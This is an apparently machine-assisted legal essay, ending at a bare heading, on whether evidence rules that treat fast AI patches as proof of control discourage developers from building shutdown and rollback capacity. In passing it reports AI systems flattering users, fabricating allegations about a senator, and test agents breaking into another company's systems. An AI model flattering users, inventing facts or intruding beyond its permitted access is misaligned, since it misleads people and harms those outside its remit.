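# Whether treating fast patching as proof of control discourages AI developers from building shutdown capacity

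## Patches, shutdown tools and the rule on later repairs

Companies that offer AI systems over the internet can often change or disable them within hours of learning about a problem. Someone harmed by such a system may then argue in court that the quick fix proves the company controlled the system and should be liable for the harm. If courts accept this argument, developers may have a reason not to build the tools that make fast fixes possible. Judges had a similar worry about railways and sawmills in the nineteenth century. The rule they settled on, now Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, is the main legal model for the AI question.

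In an invented case, a woman asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain. The chatbot recommends two products that give off chlorine gas when mixed, and the fumes injure her lungs. Her husband reports the conversation to the developer, which within eight hours adds a filter that stops the chatbot from recommending the mixture to any user. She sues. The developer argues that the chatbot is a tool that its users steer. Her lawyer offers the speed and reach of the fix as evidence that the developer controls the chatbot.

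### What a developer can do to a hosted model

The chatbot in this case is a hosted model, meaning that it runs on servers the developer owns or rents, and users reach it through a website or an app. The developer therefore keeps the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into an output), the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and any filters on inputs or outputs. Changing any of these in a system already in use is called a patch, and returning to an earlier version is called a rollback.

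OpenAI used both a patch and a rollback in April 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, monitored its use over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The programmer Simon Willison published a comparison of the system prompts before and after the change, which shows that the earlier one instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Rewriting a few sentences like that is quick, but the rollback also required a stored copy of the old version, a way to move traffic back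 to it, and people who were watching on a weekend and had permission to act.

Developers can also leave a model as it is and restrict who may use it, or for what. Elon Musk's company xAI restricted image generation in its chatbot Grok on January 8, 2026. By then, Grok had produced hundreds of thousands of explicit images of women and minors, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in a suit reported by KQED. A developer can block a single feature only if engineers built it to be switched off separately, and can block a group of users only if it knows who they are. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that the company could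 not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic restored global access on July 1, after training a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried officials. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says developers should consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality.

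Full shutdown may be simpler than any of this for a chatbot on a website, but it gets harder once other systems rely on the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a safety constraint for deployments where technical or operational dependencies block a safe rollback or shutdown. It requires that the ability to roll back or shut down safely be restored before the AI system continues with safety-relevant actions. If losses have already resulted, the fallback is to cut off the infrastructure, isolate the network or revoke the system's credentials.

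Shutdown capacity means the tools, access rights, staff and procedures that let a developer disable, restrict, roll back or patch a system quickly. Perez makes a related objection to the phrase "kill switch", because a switch is useless if nobody has the authority to press it or knows what evidence would justify doing so. He had two language models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database, and the analysis found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through software tools. The percentages are rough because the database covers only reported incidents and language models classified them, but they suggest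 that nobody should take the capacity to stop a system for granted.

None of these measures reaches model weights that other people have downloaded. A copy runs on its new owner's computer without contacting the developer, so the developer can't send it a patch or a command to stop. The developer can publish a better version and ask people to switch. In the fall of 2025 Google's Gemma, a model with downloadable weights, invented sexual misconduct allegations against US Senator Marsha Blackburn. She published a letter of complaint, and within hours Google announced that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Google said that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and never meant it to answer factual questions (Fortune, 2025). Three weeks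 later Blackburn wrote in a second letter that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, and pointed out that the removal did nothing about copies already running in other companies' products (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025).

Her complaint about the copies was right on the engineering. California lawmakers ran into the same limit with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of the models and derivatives they controlled.

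### Three inferences from one patch

The woman with the injured lungs would probably bring two claims, one in negligence and one in strict product liability. In negligence, she must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. Control matters mostly to the duty, because people seldom have a legal duty to make safe what is in someone else's charge. In strict product liability, she must show that the product was defective and that the defect hurt her, but not that the developer was careless. Control matters there because she must usually show that the defect existed when the product left the maker's hands, a test that is awkward to apply to a hosted model, which never leaves them. Control-based liability is any rule that makes responsibility depend on having had control over the harmful thing.

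Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. They have traditionally hesitated to treat software as one, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. In 2025, however, a federal court in Florida allowed a strict liability claim for defective design against Character Technologies to proceed, without deciding whether the company was liable. The core allegation, according to George Mason University (2026), is that the company's chatbot contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as part of a wider trend. Claimants also plead defective design and negligence together, as Ashley St. Clair does in her complaint against xAI over sexual images that she says Grok made of her, which MLex reported in *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok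 deepfakes* (2026).

Under either theory, her lawyer could use the filter in the drain case to support three different conclusions.

Under the fault inference, a later fix shows that the developer was wrong not to have made it earlier. St. Clair told CNN (2026), "If you have to add safety after harm, that is not safety." But the drain chatbot's developer learned something at ten in the morning. Perhaps it should have known already, but the filter does not prove that. The speed of the fix is little evidence either way. A developer that acts in eight hours may be conscientious, or it may have known about the danger for months and had the filter half written. The patch alone does not establish which is true, but internal documents would.

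The feasibility inference treats a later fix as evidence that the precaution was possible. It matters in both kinds of claim. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing blame for AI harms, treats the availability of a feasible, less risky design as evidence of a defect, and a failure to test for weaknesses and patch them as strong evidence of carelessness. Blackburn made a similar argument, using a sister product instead of a patch. After Google called false outputs unavoidable in language models, she replied that its flagship model, Gemini, did not invent the allegations when given the same question, so prevention was technically possible. In the drain case, the speed of the fix is some evidence of feasibility, since a filter that took one afternoon cannot have been very hard or expensive to build. But the developer knew exactly which recipe to block, so the quick fix is poor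 evidence that it could have listed every dangerous mixture in advance.

The control inference is that a developer able to fix or disable a chatbot controlled it and can be held responsible for it. Developers do dispute control. When xAI sued a user it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards, it described Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. St. Clair's complaint describes xAI as a company with "every tool and advantage at its disposal", and she could readily cite a same-day fix as evidence of xAI's control.

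How much an intervention proves about control depends on the kind of intervention. In July 2026 some 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Nobody would conclude that Hugging Face controlled the agents because it could stop their activity. The developer in the drain case did something much closer to control, since it changed what its chatbot would write for every user in the world. Even so, being able to change the chatbot's future answers is different from having had a part in its past ones. The patch shows that the developer could alter the chatbot's output, but holding the developer responsible for that output requires a separate legal rule.

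### Where Rule 407 comes from

A repair made after an accident invites the same reasoning, but English judges refused early on to treat it as proof of fault. Wadsworth, in *Forma Scientific v. Biosera and the Admissibility of Evidence*, traces the rule to *Hart v. Lancashire & Yorkshire Railway* (1869), in which a railway company improved its tracks after an accident and the injured side offered this as proof of negligence. Baron Bramwell excluded the evidence. He reasoned that admitting it would mean holding that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older" it must have been "foolish before".

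The US Supreme Court adopted the same position in 1892, in *Columbia and Puget Sound Railroad Company v. Hawthorne*. A pulley weighing about fifty pounds had fallen from a sawmill machine onto the worker using it. Only a nut on the end of a pipe held the pulley in place, and the nut worked loose because its thread ran the same way as the pulley turned. The company afterwards put a rod through the shaft, with nuts on the end, and set planks underneath to catch anything that fell. The trial judge let the jury hear about these changes, and the jury awarded the worker $10,000. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Gray wrote that a precaution against future accidents is not an admission about the past one, and that hearing about it distracts jurors and prejudices them against the defendant. He quoted a Minnesota judge who had argued that more careful people are more likely to add safeguards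 after an accident, so a court that counts the safeguards against them "holds out an inducement for continued negligence".

Gray also addressed an older Massachusetts case, *Readman v. Conway*, which matters more for AI than the sawmill case does. After someone was hurt on a defective platform, the landowners argued that their tenants were responsible for repairing it. But the landowners had repaired it themselves after the accident, and the Massachusetts court admitted those repairs as evidence of who was responsible. Gray saw no conflict with his own ruling. So the control inference, or something very like it, was acceptable to the Supreme Court on the same day that it rejected the fault inference.

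Congress wrote the rule into the new Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, with almost no debate. The text barred later repairs as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct" but did not mention defective products. American courts had recognized strict product liability only since 1963, and such claims multiplied in the 1970s. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) describes how the federal appeals courts divided. A few held that the rule did not apply when negligence was not in issue, while most applied it anyway. A 1997 amendment adopted the majority view and extended the rule to product defects and missing warnings.

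Many state courts, by contrast, admitted evidence of later repairs in product cases. Among states that had decided the question, Wadsworth counted sixteen that admitted it and eight that excluded it around 2000. A claimant who sues an AI developer over a defective product may therefore be able to show a jury evidence of the patch in some courts but not others.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now covers any later measure that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely, which lawyers call a subsequent remedial measure. The claimant may not use it to prove that the defendant was negligent or otherwise culpable, that a product or its design was defective, or that the product needed a warning. The court may admit it for other purposes, such as impeachment (attacking a witness's credibility) or proving ownership, control or the feasibility of precautions if the parties dispute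 them.

Federal courts still disagree about whether the rule excludes only measures taken in response to the claimant's injury. McQuillan contrasts two medical device cases. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance* (2007), an appeals court excluded a new warning label without asking why the company had changed it. In *In re Davol* (2021), a trial court in Ohio required a causal link between the injury and the later measure, because otherwise even a change made ten years afterwards would qualify. The disagreement could matter a good deal for AI models because they change so often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. By analogy with *Chlopek*, a routine update that happened to make the drain advice less likely would be excluded, but under the *Davol* approach it might be admitted. The same-day filter was a direct response to the complaint, so it counts as a subsequent remedial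 measure under either approach.

A developer's own account of what went wrong has less protection from use in court than the repair does. The Trucking Law Committee (2006) of the defense lawyers' association DRI describes a split among courts over whether to admit reports of accident investigations. Alaska's supreme court admitted a city's report on a fall in a shower, reasoning that an investigation is not a "measure", but excluded evidence of the safety bars that the city then installed. The Massachusetts court excluded a bus company's report, reasoning that no one can fix a problem without first finding its cause. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI calls the decision to release the update "the wrong call". A court that followed Alaska would probably let a claimant read that sentence to the jury even if it excluded evidence of the rollback.

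### The official grounds, and the uses the rule allows

The Advisory Committee that drafted Rule 407 gave two grounds for it. The first is that repairs are weak evidence of fault, because a repair is just as consistent with pure accident or the injured person's carelessness as with the defendant's fault. The committee conceded that this would not justify exclusion on its own, since fault remains a possible explanation. The second ground, which it called "more impressive," is a social policy of encouraging people to take steps that improve safety, or at least not discouraging them. The Trucking Law Committee notes a rival view that the risk of prejudice justifies the rule better, and critics have long doubted that companies consider Rule 407 when deciding on repairs.

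People who worry about shutdown capacity rely on the policy reason for Rule 407, which is that the law shouldn't discourage repairs after an accident. That reason fits the drain case well on the question of fault. At ten in the morning, the developer can patch the model or wait. Other users may be about to ask about their own drains, so nobody should want the developer's lawyers to advise waiting. Rule 407 removes one reason to wait, because the patch can't be used as evidence that the developer was at fault.

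The rule bars evidence of later repairs only when it is offered to prove fault, a defect or missing warnings. The committee illustrated the permitted uses with two cases. In *Powers v. J. B. Michael & Co.* (1964), the court admitted evidence that a road contractor put up warning signs after an accident, to show that the contractor controlled that stretch of road. In *Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown* (1961), the court admitted evidence of a later redesign of an alternator shaft, to show that a safer design had been feasible. Applied to AI, the reasoning in *Powers* would treat a filter that a developer added after an incident as evidence that the developer controlled the system. *Powers* alone does not show how far later courts have taken this inference, and a judge can still exclude the evidence under Rule 403 when the danger of prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

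A later repair can be admitted to prove control or feasibility only if the parties dispute that point, so a defendant can keep the repair out on those grounds by conceding it. The Trucking Law Committee recommends that defense lawyers do so when the issue is not really in doubt. A trucking company loses nothing by admitting that it controlled its own drivers, but an AI developer that blames users or business customers for controlling the system would give up its defense by conceding control. The developer has to choose between contesting control, which lets the jury hear about the patch, and conceding control to keep the patch out.

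### Capacity comes before the harm

The developer could write and release the filter in eight hours only because, months earlier, it had put in place a complaints channel that someone reads, a place in the software for a filter, and engineers with permission to change the live system. The 1997 committee note states that measures taken before the event that caused the injury fall outside the exclusion, even when they came after the product's design or manufacture. Rule 407 therefore does not exclude evidence of shutdown capacity that existed when the chatbot gave its advice. A claimant can show the jury the developer's rollback manual as proof of control, or of anything else to which it is relevant, without needing an exception.

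Rule 407 can apply to a tool in one lawsuit and not in another. Suppose that the developer responds to the drain case by building a system that can withdraw any feature within a minute. That system is a subsequent remedial measure in the woman's lawsuit. In a lawsuit over a different injury the following year, Rule 407 doesn't apply because the system is part of how the company operates.

Automation makes it harder to tell whether the rule on later repairs applies. In *Pearl v. Chicago Transit Authority* (1988), an Illinois court held that the reasons for excluding later measures did not apply to the automatic dismissal of bus drivers after certain accidents under a fixed company policy. The case extends to software only by analogy. But a developer that programs its servers to roll back whenever complaints pass some threshold has also made its decision in advance, and a court could reason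 that there is no later choice for the rule to encourage.

Timing also changes the incentive. A railway deciding whether to improve its tracks after an accident knows about the danger and can expect to pay for the next injury. A developer deciding whether to fund fast rollback before any accident faces a cost, an uncertain benefit, and perhaps a lawyer's warning that the capacity will one day help show that the developer was in control. Rule 407 does not remove that risk, because it does not cover what a developer builds before an accident, and it allows a later patch as evidence of control when the developer denies having control.

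## The case that the inference discourages shutdown capacity

If developers are held responsible for what they have shown they can control, a fast rollback system makes each accident smaller but also makes the developer more likely to have to pay for the damage. A developer that considers only its own costs will build the system only if smaller accidents save it more than the extra liability costs.

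Legal scholars have argued for most steps in this reasoning, but mainly in work on agency law, cars and evidence in general, so applying their arguments to AI patches requires some analogy.

### How control can add to liability

The problem is clearest in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Whether someone must pay for an agent's wrongs depends largely on how much they control what the agent does. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2025) considers what would happen if courts applied this rule unchanged to AI systems. He quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who warned in 2021 that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Kolt shares this concern and would instead allocate liability by each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it.

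Oliver warns that a test of actual control rewards people for having less of it. Neither this warning nor Kolt's use of it concerns patching. But shutdown capacity is one of the most direct forms of control a developer can have, so the warning applies to it if courts consider only how much control the developer had, not how much it should have had.

Product liability gives another reason for the same worry, and its literature does discuss remote updates. In *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2013), Bryant Walker Smith argues that companies have increasing knowledge of, access to, and control over the products they have sold. In 2009, for example, Amazon remotely deleted unauthorized editions of several books, including George Orwell's *1984*, from its customers' Kindles. In a 2013 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith describes the ability to "virtually recall" a product by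 updating it automatically or, in an extreme case, disabling it.

Smith expects this closeness to expand what sellers owe to people their products endanger. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, describes warning customers after a sale as potentially "daunting" and always costly. That description is much less plausible for a company that updates its customers' software several times a month than for one that sold a lawnmower through a hardware store ten years ago.

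Shutdown capacity can hurt a developer in court even when nobody disputes control. Suppose the drain developer had a system that could withdraw any feature within a minute, but still took eight hours to stop the dangerous advice. Someone injured in the seventh hour could ask why the company took so long. A developer without the system could answer that it worked as fast as its tools allowed. Better tools make every delay look worse, even when the developer had a good reason for it, such as checking that the complaint was real.

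Smith does not conclude that companies will retreat from their products, and he argues that uncertainty about liability could lead them to seek even more control. But a lawyer who reads only his account of expanding duties would have grounds to tell a client that remote access is a legal risk.

The lawyer also could not promise that Rule 407 would keep a future patch out of evidence. McQuillan points out that the phrase "subsequent remedial measures" appears only in the rule's title, and that the text never expressly defines which measures it covers.

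### When building costs the developer more than it saves

A simple model shows how large these effects must be to change the developer's decision. In the model, λ is the number of harmful incidents a year. Each incident does H0 dollars of harm if the developer has no shutdown capacity and a smaller amount, H1, if it does. The chance that a court holds the developer liable for an incident is p0 without the capacity and p1 with it. The capacity costs c dollars a year. The model assumes that a liable developer pays for the whole harm and that the capacity doesn't affect how many incidents happen.

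Without the capacity, the developer expects to pay λ·p0·H0 a year. With it, the developer expects to pay λ·p1·H1 in damages plus the running cost c. It therefore builds only if

λ(p0·H0 − p1·H1) > c.

Society bears the harm whether or not a court makes the developer pay for it, so the chances of liability drop out. Society gains from the capacity if

λ(H0 − H1) > c.

Running cost aside, the developer loses money by building the capacity when p1/p0 is greater than H0/H1. The capacity saves the developer money only if it reduces the harm by a larger factor than it raises the chance of liability. A tool that halves the harm but triples the chance of liability loses the developer money, even if it protects many people.

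The following figures are invented. An incident occurs once every two years (λ = 0.5), and each one causes $100 million of harm if the developer has no shutdown capacity. The capacity costs $3 million a year to run, and building it raises the developer's chance of liability from 0.3 to 0.8.

| | No capacity | Capacity cuts harm to $60m | Capacity cuts harm to $20m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of liability | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
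| Expected damages per year | $15m | $24m | $8m |
| Running cost per year | none | $3m | $3m |
| Developer's total per year | $15m | $27m | $11m |
| Society's total per year (harm plus running cost) | $50m | $33m | $13m |

If the capacity cuts the harm to $60 million, the developer pays $27 million a year with it and $15 million without it. The developer therefore doesn't build it, although it would save society $17 million a year after its cost. If the capacity cuts the harm to $20 million, the developer pays $11 million a year with it and builds it. The capacity can therefore pay for itself despite the control inference, but only if it is very effective.

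With these figures, the developer builds shutdown capacity only if it would bring the harm below $30 million, while society would gain from any capacity that brought the harm below $94 million. The control inference explains only part of that gap. If the developer's chance of liability were 0.3 whether or not it built the capacity, it would still ignore most of the harm it caused, and would build only if the harm fell below $80 million. The inference explains why the developer also rejects capacity that would leave the harm between $30 million and $80 million.

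A rise in p1 from 0.3 to 0.8 is a lot to expect from one kind of evidence, but a much smaller rise is enough to change the developer's decision. When the capacity cuts the harm to $60 million, the developer decides against building it once p1 passes 0.4, which is ten percentage points above the starting value.

The chance of liability can rise by that much only if control is in real doubt to begin with. A company that runs its own chatbot on its own servers will struggle to deny control with or without a good rollback system, so the system may add little to the claimant's case. A company that supplies a model to businesses, which then write their own instructions and filters, can deny control more believably, and a rollback system could weaken that denial. The argument is stronger for the supplier than for the company in the drain case.

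The model also assumes that the developer can pay for the harm it causes, which may not hold when the harm is very large. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release an AI model in two ways. Both carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $1 trillion of property damage under the cautious release and $5 trillion under the more profitable one. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the developer either way, so it has no financial reason to choose the cautious release.

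Ramakrishnan does not discuss shutdown capacity, but the same arithmetic applies to it. If the harm would exceed the developer's assets even after a quick shutdown, limiting the harm saves the developer nothing, and any increase in the chance of liability is a pure loss. The developer would therefore have the least financial reason to build shutdown capacity for the disasters in which it would be most valuable to the public.

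Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law handles such cases better because a developer that takes precautions has some chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. He imagines a company's general counsel using this point to argue for better testing and safeguards. A shutdown tool is also a precaution, so in a negligence case it could help the claimant prove control and the developer prove care, and p1 would reflect both effects. If jurors gave enough credit for the precaution, p1 could even be lower than p0, which would give the developer another reason to build the tool. The argument that the inference discourages shutdown capacity is therefore stronger where the developer can't defend itself by showing reasonable care.

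### Using the tools, and using them fast

Treating fast patching as proof of control could distort more than a developer's decision about whether to build shutdown capacity. It could also distort decisions about whether to use existing tools, how quickly to use them, what records to keep, and whether to leave changes to customers or other outsiders.

Once a developer has built a rollback system, it has already spent much of the money, and a claimant can tell the jury about the system whether or not anyone has used it. Using the system therefore adds less legal exposure than building it did, but it still adds some, because a filter that changed a chatbot's answers around the world is more persuasive evidence of control than a manual explaining how to install one. That added exposure would hardly stop a developer from blocking a recipe for chlorine gas. But if the complaint is vague and the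 harm looks minor, the developer might add a sentence to its terms of service instead of changing the model.

In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, Cassandra Burke Robertson (2024) wants the law to encourage regular software updates in cars that share the driving with a human. A court that considers only whether a car was defective when it left the factory may excuse the manufacturer because its software was state of the art at the time. Robertson wants courts to evaluate the software as a component product that the manufacturer keeps supplying, which would give the manufacturer a reason to fix weaknesses discovered later. She cites as a useful update a Tesla feature that disables Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, for the rest of a drive if the driver repeatedly ignores its alerts.

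Her proposal would also worry the manufacturer's lawyers, because each update would add to the places where the company can be sued. American courts can usually hear a case against an out-of-state company only if the company has relevant contacts with the state. Robertson argues that sending an update to a car creates such a contact. A person injured because of the software could then sue in the state where the car received the update, even if the sale and the crash happened elsewhere. She regards this as an advantage because it gives injured people a better chance of suing all the responsible companies together.

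On balance, however, Robertson expects liability to encourage updates. She points to a recall of more than 360,000 Teslas over software that could drive unsafely around intersections. Customers had often paid $15,000 for the feature and might reasonably claim compensation for the weeks when they couldn't safely use it. A manufacturer can avoid such claims by sending out fixes before a regulator orders them. Robertson's work supports the assumption that liability rules influence how often companies patch, but she does not treat updates as proof of control.

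A fix within hours looks more like control than a change in the next scheduled release does, so a developer that wanted to appear less in charge could hold the filter back for a few weeks and ship it among fifty unrelated changes. *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2010) argues that people in other fields sometimes put off stopping a harm for the sake of evidence. According to the paper, owners of land and intellectual property often let a harmful activity continue longer than necessary to gather better proof of the damage, and police often let offenders carry out crimes to improve the chance of a conviction.

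These examples establish a general premise about evidence and have nothing to do with software. They also differ from the AI case in that the landowner waits to create helpful evidence, whereas the developer would wait to avoid creating harmful evidence. Another of their examples is that doctors often send patients for unnecessary and even harmful examinations to create a record of going beyond the call of duty, which suggests that developers might do too much instead of too little. A developer with the same instincts would roll back its model at the slightest complaint and announce it every time. A concern for evidence could therefore push the developer in either direction, depending on whether it is more afraid of looking powerful or of looking careless.

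In the drain case, the developer should be more afraid of looking careless. Anyone the chatbot hurts after ten in the morning can say that the developer knew about the mixture and did nothing, which is a very clear negligence claim. Deliberate delay makes more sense when the harm builds up slowly and is hard to trace, as it might if a chatbot made some users more dependent on it. No single complaint then establishes when the developer learned of the harm, and it could describe almost any delay as further study.

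### Keeping fewer records

A company can avoid keeping records more easily than it can avoid making repairs, and outsiders are unlikely to notice that the records are missing. Ramakrishnan argues that the risk of bad publicity gives companies with potentially dangerous products a reason not to investigate the dangers, and that the prospect of lawsuits strengthens it. Test results and internal reports create what he calls "attack surface" for the claimant's lawyers. They may help prove that the product caused the harm, and they may also show that the company knew about the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages, awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

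He is writing about evidence of risk and causation, so his argument supplies only a premise for one about shutdown records, but the remaining step is short. An engineer's log might show that the company switched off image generation for a whole country in four minutes, and that a manager rejected a rollback proposed on Thursday because of a product launch on Friday. A claimant would want both entries. A cautious company could respond by discussing rollbacks only by telephone, deleting its logs after a month, or no longer writing reviews of what went wrong.

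Keeping fewer records and publishing less about failures would weaken shutdown capacity. Engineers can't restore the last safe version of a model unless someone has recorded which version was running and what changed. They also learn from earlier failures, including those at other companies. OpenAI's public account of the GPT-4o rollback gives a detailed timeline that other developers can study, but a company worried that a fast fix would be treated as proof of control would have good reason not to publish one.

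Companies also have a reason to keep the records. Ramakrishnan notes that a company can use evidence of its own diligence to show that it took reasonable care, and a log of prompt, sensible interventions would be such evidence. But the company must decide whether to keep a log before it knows what the log will contain. If it expects some embarrassing entries, it may prefer not to keep one.

### Leaving changes to someone else

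A developer can also reduce the evidence of its control by choosing not to have control. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights or offer the model through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. If an attacker uses the API for a cyberattack, the developer's logs may show that its model was used. If the attacker uses a downloaded copy, the victims will often struggle to prove which model it was. Since claimants must prove causation, the developer has a legal incentive to publish the weights, which is the riskier form of release.

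Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may decide that choosing the riskier release without an adequate reason was itself careless. Strict liability doesn't offset it in this way, so he doubts that replacing negligence with strict liability would solve the problem. He calls for regulation that lets government bodies or neutral experts check whether developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

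His example is about tracing the harm to a model, but the developer also can't patch or stop a downloaded copy. A developer that publishes its weights has no logs of how people use the copies and no power over them for a claimant to cite as evidence. This legal advantage need not be the deciding reason to publish weights, since developers also do so for research and competition, but it would favor the form of release that leaves the public with the least protection.

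Developers can also hand over control less drastically, by letting business customers decide when to accept a new version of the model, write their own filters, and hold the only switch that turns the system off. This is sometimes sensible, since a hospital that has tested one version of a model doesn't want it to change overnight. But if a developer hands over control so that it can later deny having had it, the switch may end up with a customer that has no one on duty at the weekend and no way to recognize a dangerous fault.

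Kolt describes a similar shift of work toward less capable companies. Agency law holds agents with special skills to a higher standard of care, and he considers what would happen if courts held specialized AI agents to a higher standard than general-purpose ones. Companies such as OpenAI and Google might then decline to build specialized agents, leaving the work to companies with fewer resources and less reliable products. Kolt does not discuss who can shut the agents down, but in both situations a rule that requires more of the most capable company gives it a reason to leave the work to others.

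A company that published its weights for legal reasons could not get them back, even if courts abandoned the control inference the following year. Skipping a rollback system for the same reasons would be easier to reverse, because the company could still build one after its first serious accident or after a court decision that changed its lawyer's advice.

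## The case that developers will build it anyway

A developer that can't stop a faulty model quickly may find it easier to deny control in court, but the model will keep injuring people, and some of them will sue. Critics of the rule limiting evidence of later repairs have argued for decades that, for a company with many customers, the extra lawsuits from leaving a product unrepaired cost far more than letting a jury hear about the repair. They conclude that such a company will make the repair either way. If they are right, AI developers may also build shutdown capacity whether or not courts treat it as proof of control.

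### Why a mass producer would repair

The best-known statement of the argument is in the Supreme Court of California's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). In 1964 an International Harvester Scout left a canyon road and fell 500 feet, seriously injuring a passenger, Darrell Ault. Ault's experts said that metal fatigue had broken the vehicle's aluminum gear box on the road, while the company said that it broke on impact. Three years after the accident, the company began making the gear box from malleable iron. One jury failed to reach a verdict. A second jury, which heard about the change of metal, awarded Ault $700,000.

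California's version of the repair rule barred evidence of later repairs only as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", and the court decided that a strict liability claim requires neither. It also argued that the rule's safety rationale made no sense for mass producers. A landowner might leave a hole in a sidewalk for fear that fixing it would be used as evidence. But the court found it "manifestly unrealistic" that a company making tens of thousands of units would leave a defect in place, and risk "innumerable additional lawsuits", just to keep an improvement out of a trial over an earlier injury.

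The court took part of its reasoning from a 1972 note in the *Duke Law Journal*. According to the note, a distributor with thousands of defective goods on the market probably risks more by leaving them there than by losing one case. If a jury finds the product defective, later claimants with substantially similar products can use that finding, so the distributor has a reason to change the product before the next injury. Consumer organizations, federal agencies and the press add to the pressure to change it.

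Justice Clark dissented because he wanted to keep the rule. He worried that jurors who hear about a single change may give it far too much weight. Car makers change hundreds of details in each new model, he pointed out, and it would be absurd to read every change as a confession. But he thought the rule did little for safety, because a company considering a repair can't know whether a court will later admit evidence of it for some permitted purpose. So none of the seven judges defended the rule as a way to get manufacturers to make repairs.

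Leaving a hazard in place also gives the next claimant a better case. Fielding (2009), in *Rhode Island's 407 Subsequent Remedial Measure Exception*, quotes the evidence scholar Graham Lilly's observation that the first accident puts the defendant on notice of the danger. The next claimant can then say that the company knew and did nothing, which juries can punish with punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries that this threat discourages companies from investigating risks, but once a company has received a complaint like the husband's, the same threat gives it a reason to make the repair.

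The treatise writers Charles Alan Wright and Kenneth Graham, whom Fielding also quotes, argue that many defendants may never have heard of Rule 407, and that anyone who had would regard it as "a leaky shield" because of its exceptions. This is a good reason to doubt that the rule leads to many repairs. It is a weaker answer to the worry about shutdown capacity, because a manager who knows no evidence law can still fear that a repair will look like a confession. If anything, not knowing about the rule gives the manager more reason to fear this.

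### The drafters in Maine and Rhode Island

Critics persuaded two states to drop the rule. In 1975 Maine's highest court adopted rules of evidence that admitted later repairs even as proof of negligence. The adviser acknowledged the traditional fear that this would deter repairs but wrote in the note, "This rationale is unpersuasive today." *The Repair Rule* (1975), a comment in the *Maine Law Review*, defended the change. Judges could still weigh each repair's value as evidence against its potential to prejudice the jury.

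Rhode Island followed Maine in 1987. Its drafters quoted Maine's note with approval and said their rule reflected "a more realistic assessment of the policy considerations". They also thought it illogical to exclude evidence of a repair in a negligence case and admit it in a strict liability case, so they admitted it in both. They expected judges to exclude the evidence under Rule 403 in the rare case where it would be unfair or misleading.

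Maine later reversed course. The Maine Legislature's *§1403. Admission of evidence* (1995) bars later repairs as proof of negligence "notwithstanding any court rule to the contrary", but still allows them as proof of control. In 2003, in *Freeman v. Funtown/Splashtown, USA*, Maine's highest court refused to let a claimant avoid the bar by offering repairs as proof of causation, partly because allowing this would discourage repairs. By 2009, according to Fielding, Rhode Island was the only state that admitted later repairs for every purpose.

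The drafters were making a judgment about how defendants behave, and neither they nor their opponents had measurements to support their views. Carver (2000), in *Subsequent Remedial Measures 2000 and Beyond*, describes "a vacuum" of hard evidence for or against the different readings of the rule, even though he represents manufacturers, who would benefit from evidence that it works. Kansas admitted evidence of later repairs for about eighty years, until 1963, and the lawyer Victor Schwartz wrote in 1971 that no defendant there had ever produced evidence that this discouraged repairs. This only weakly supports the critics, because a defendant would be unlikely to tell a court that it had left a hazard in place to improve its chances at trial.

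### The reply in *Flaminio*

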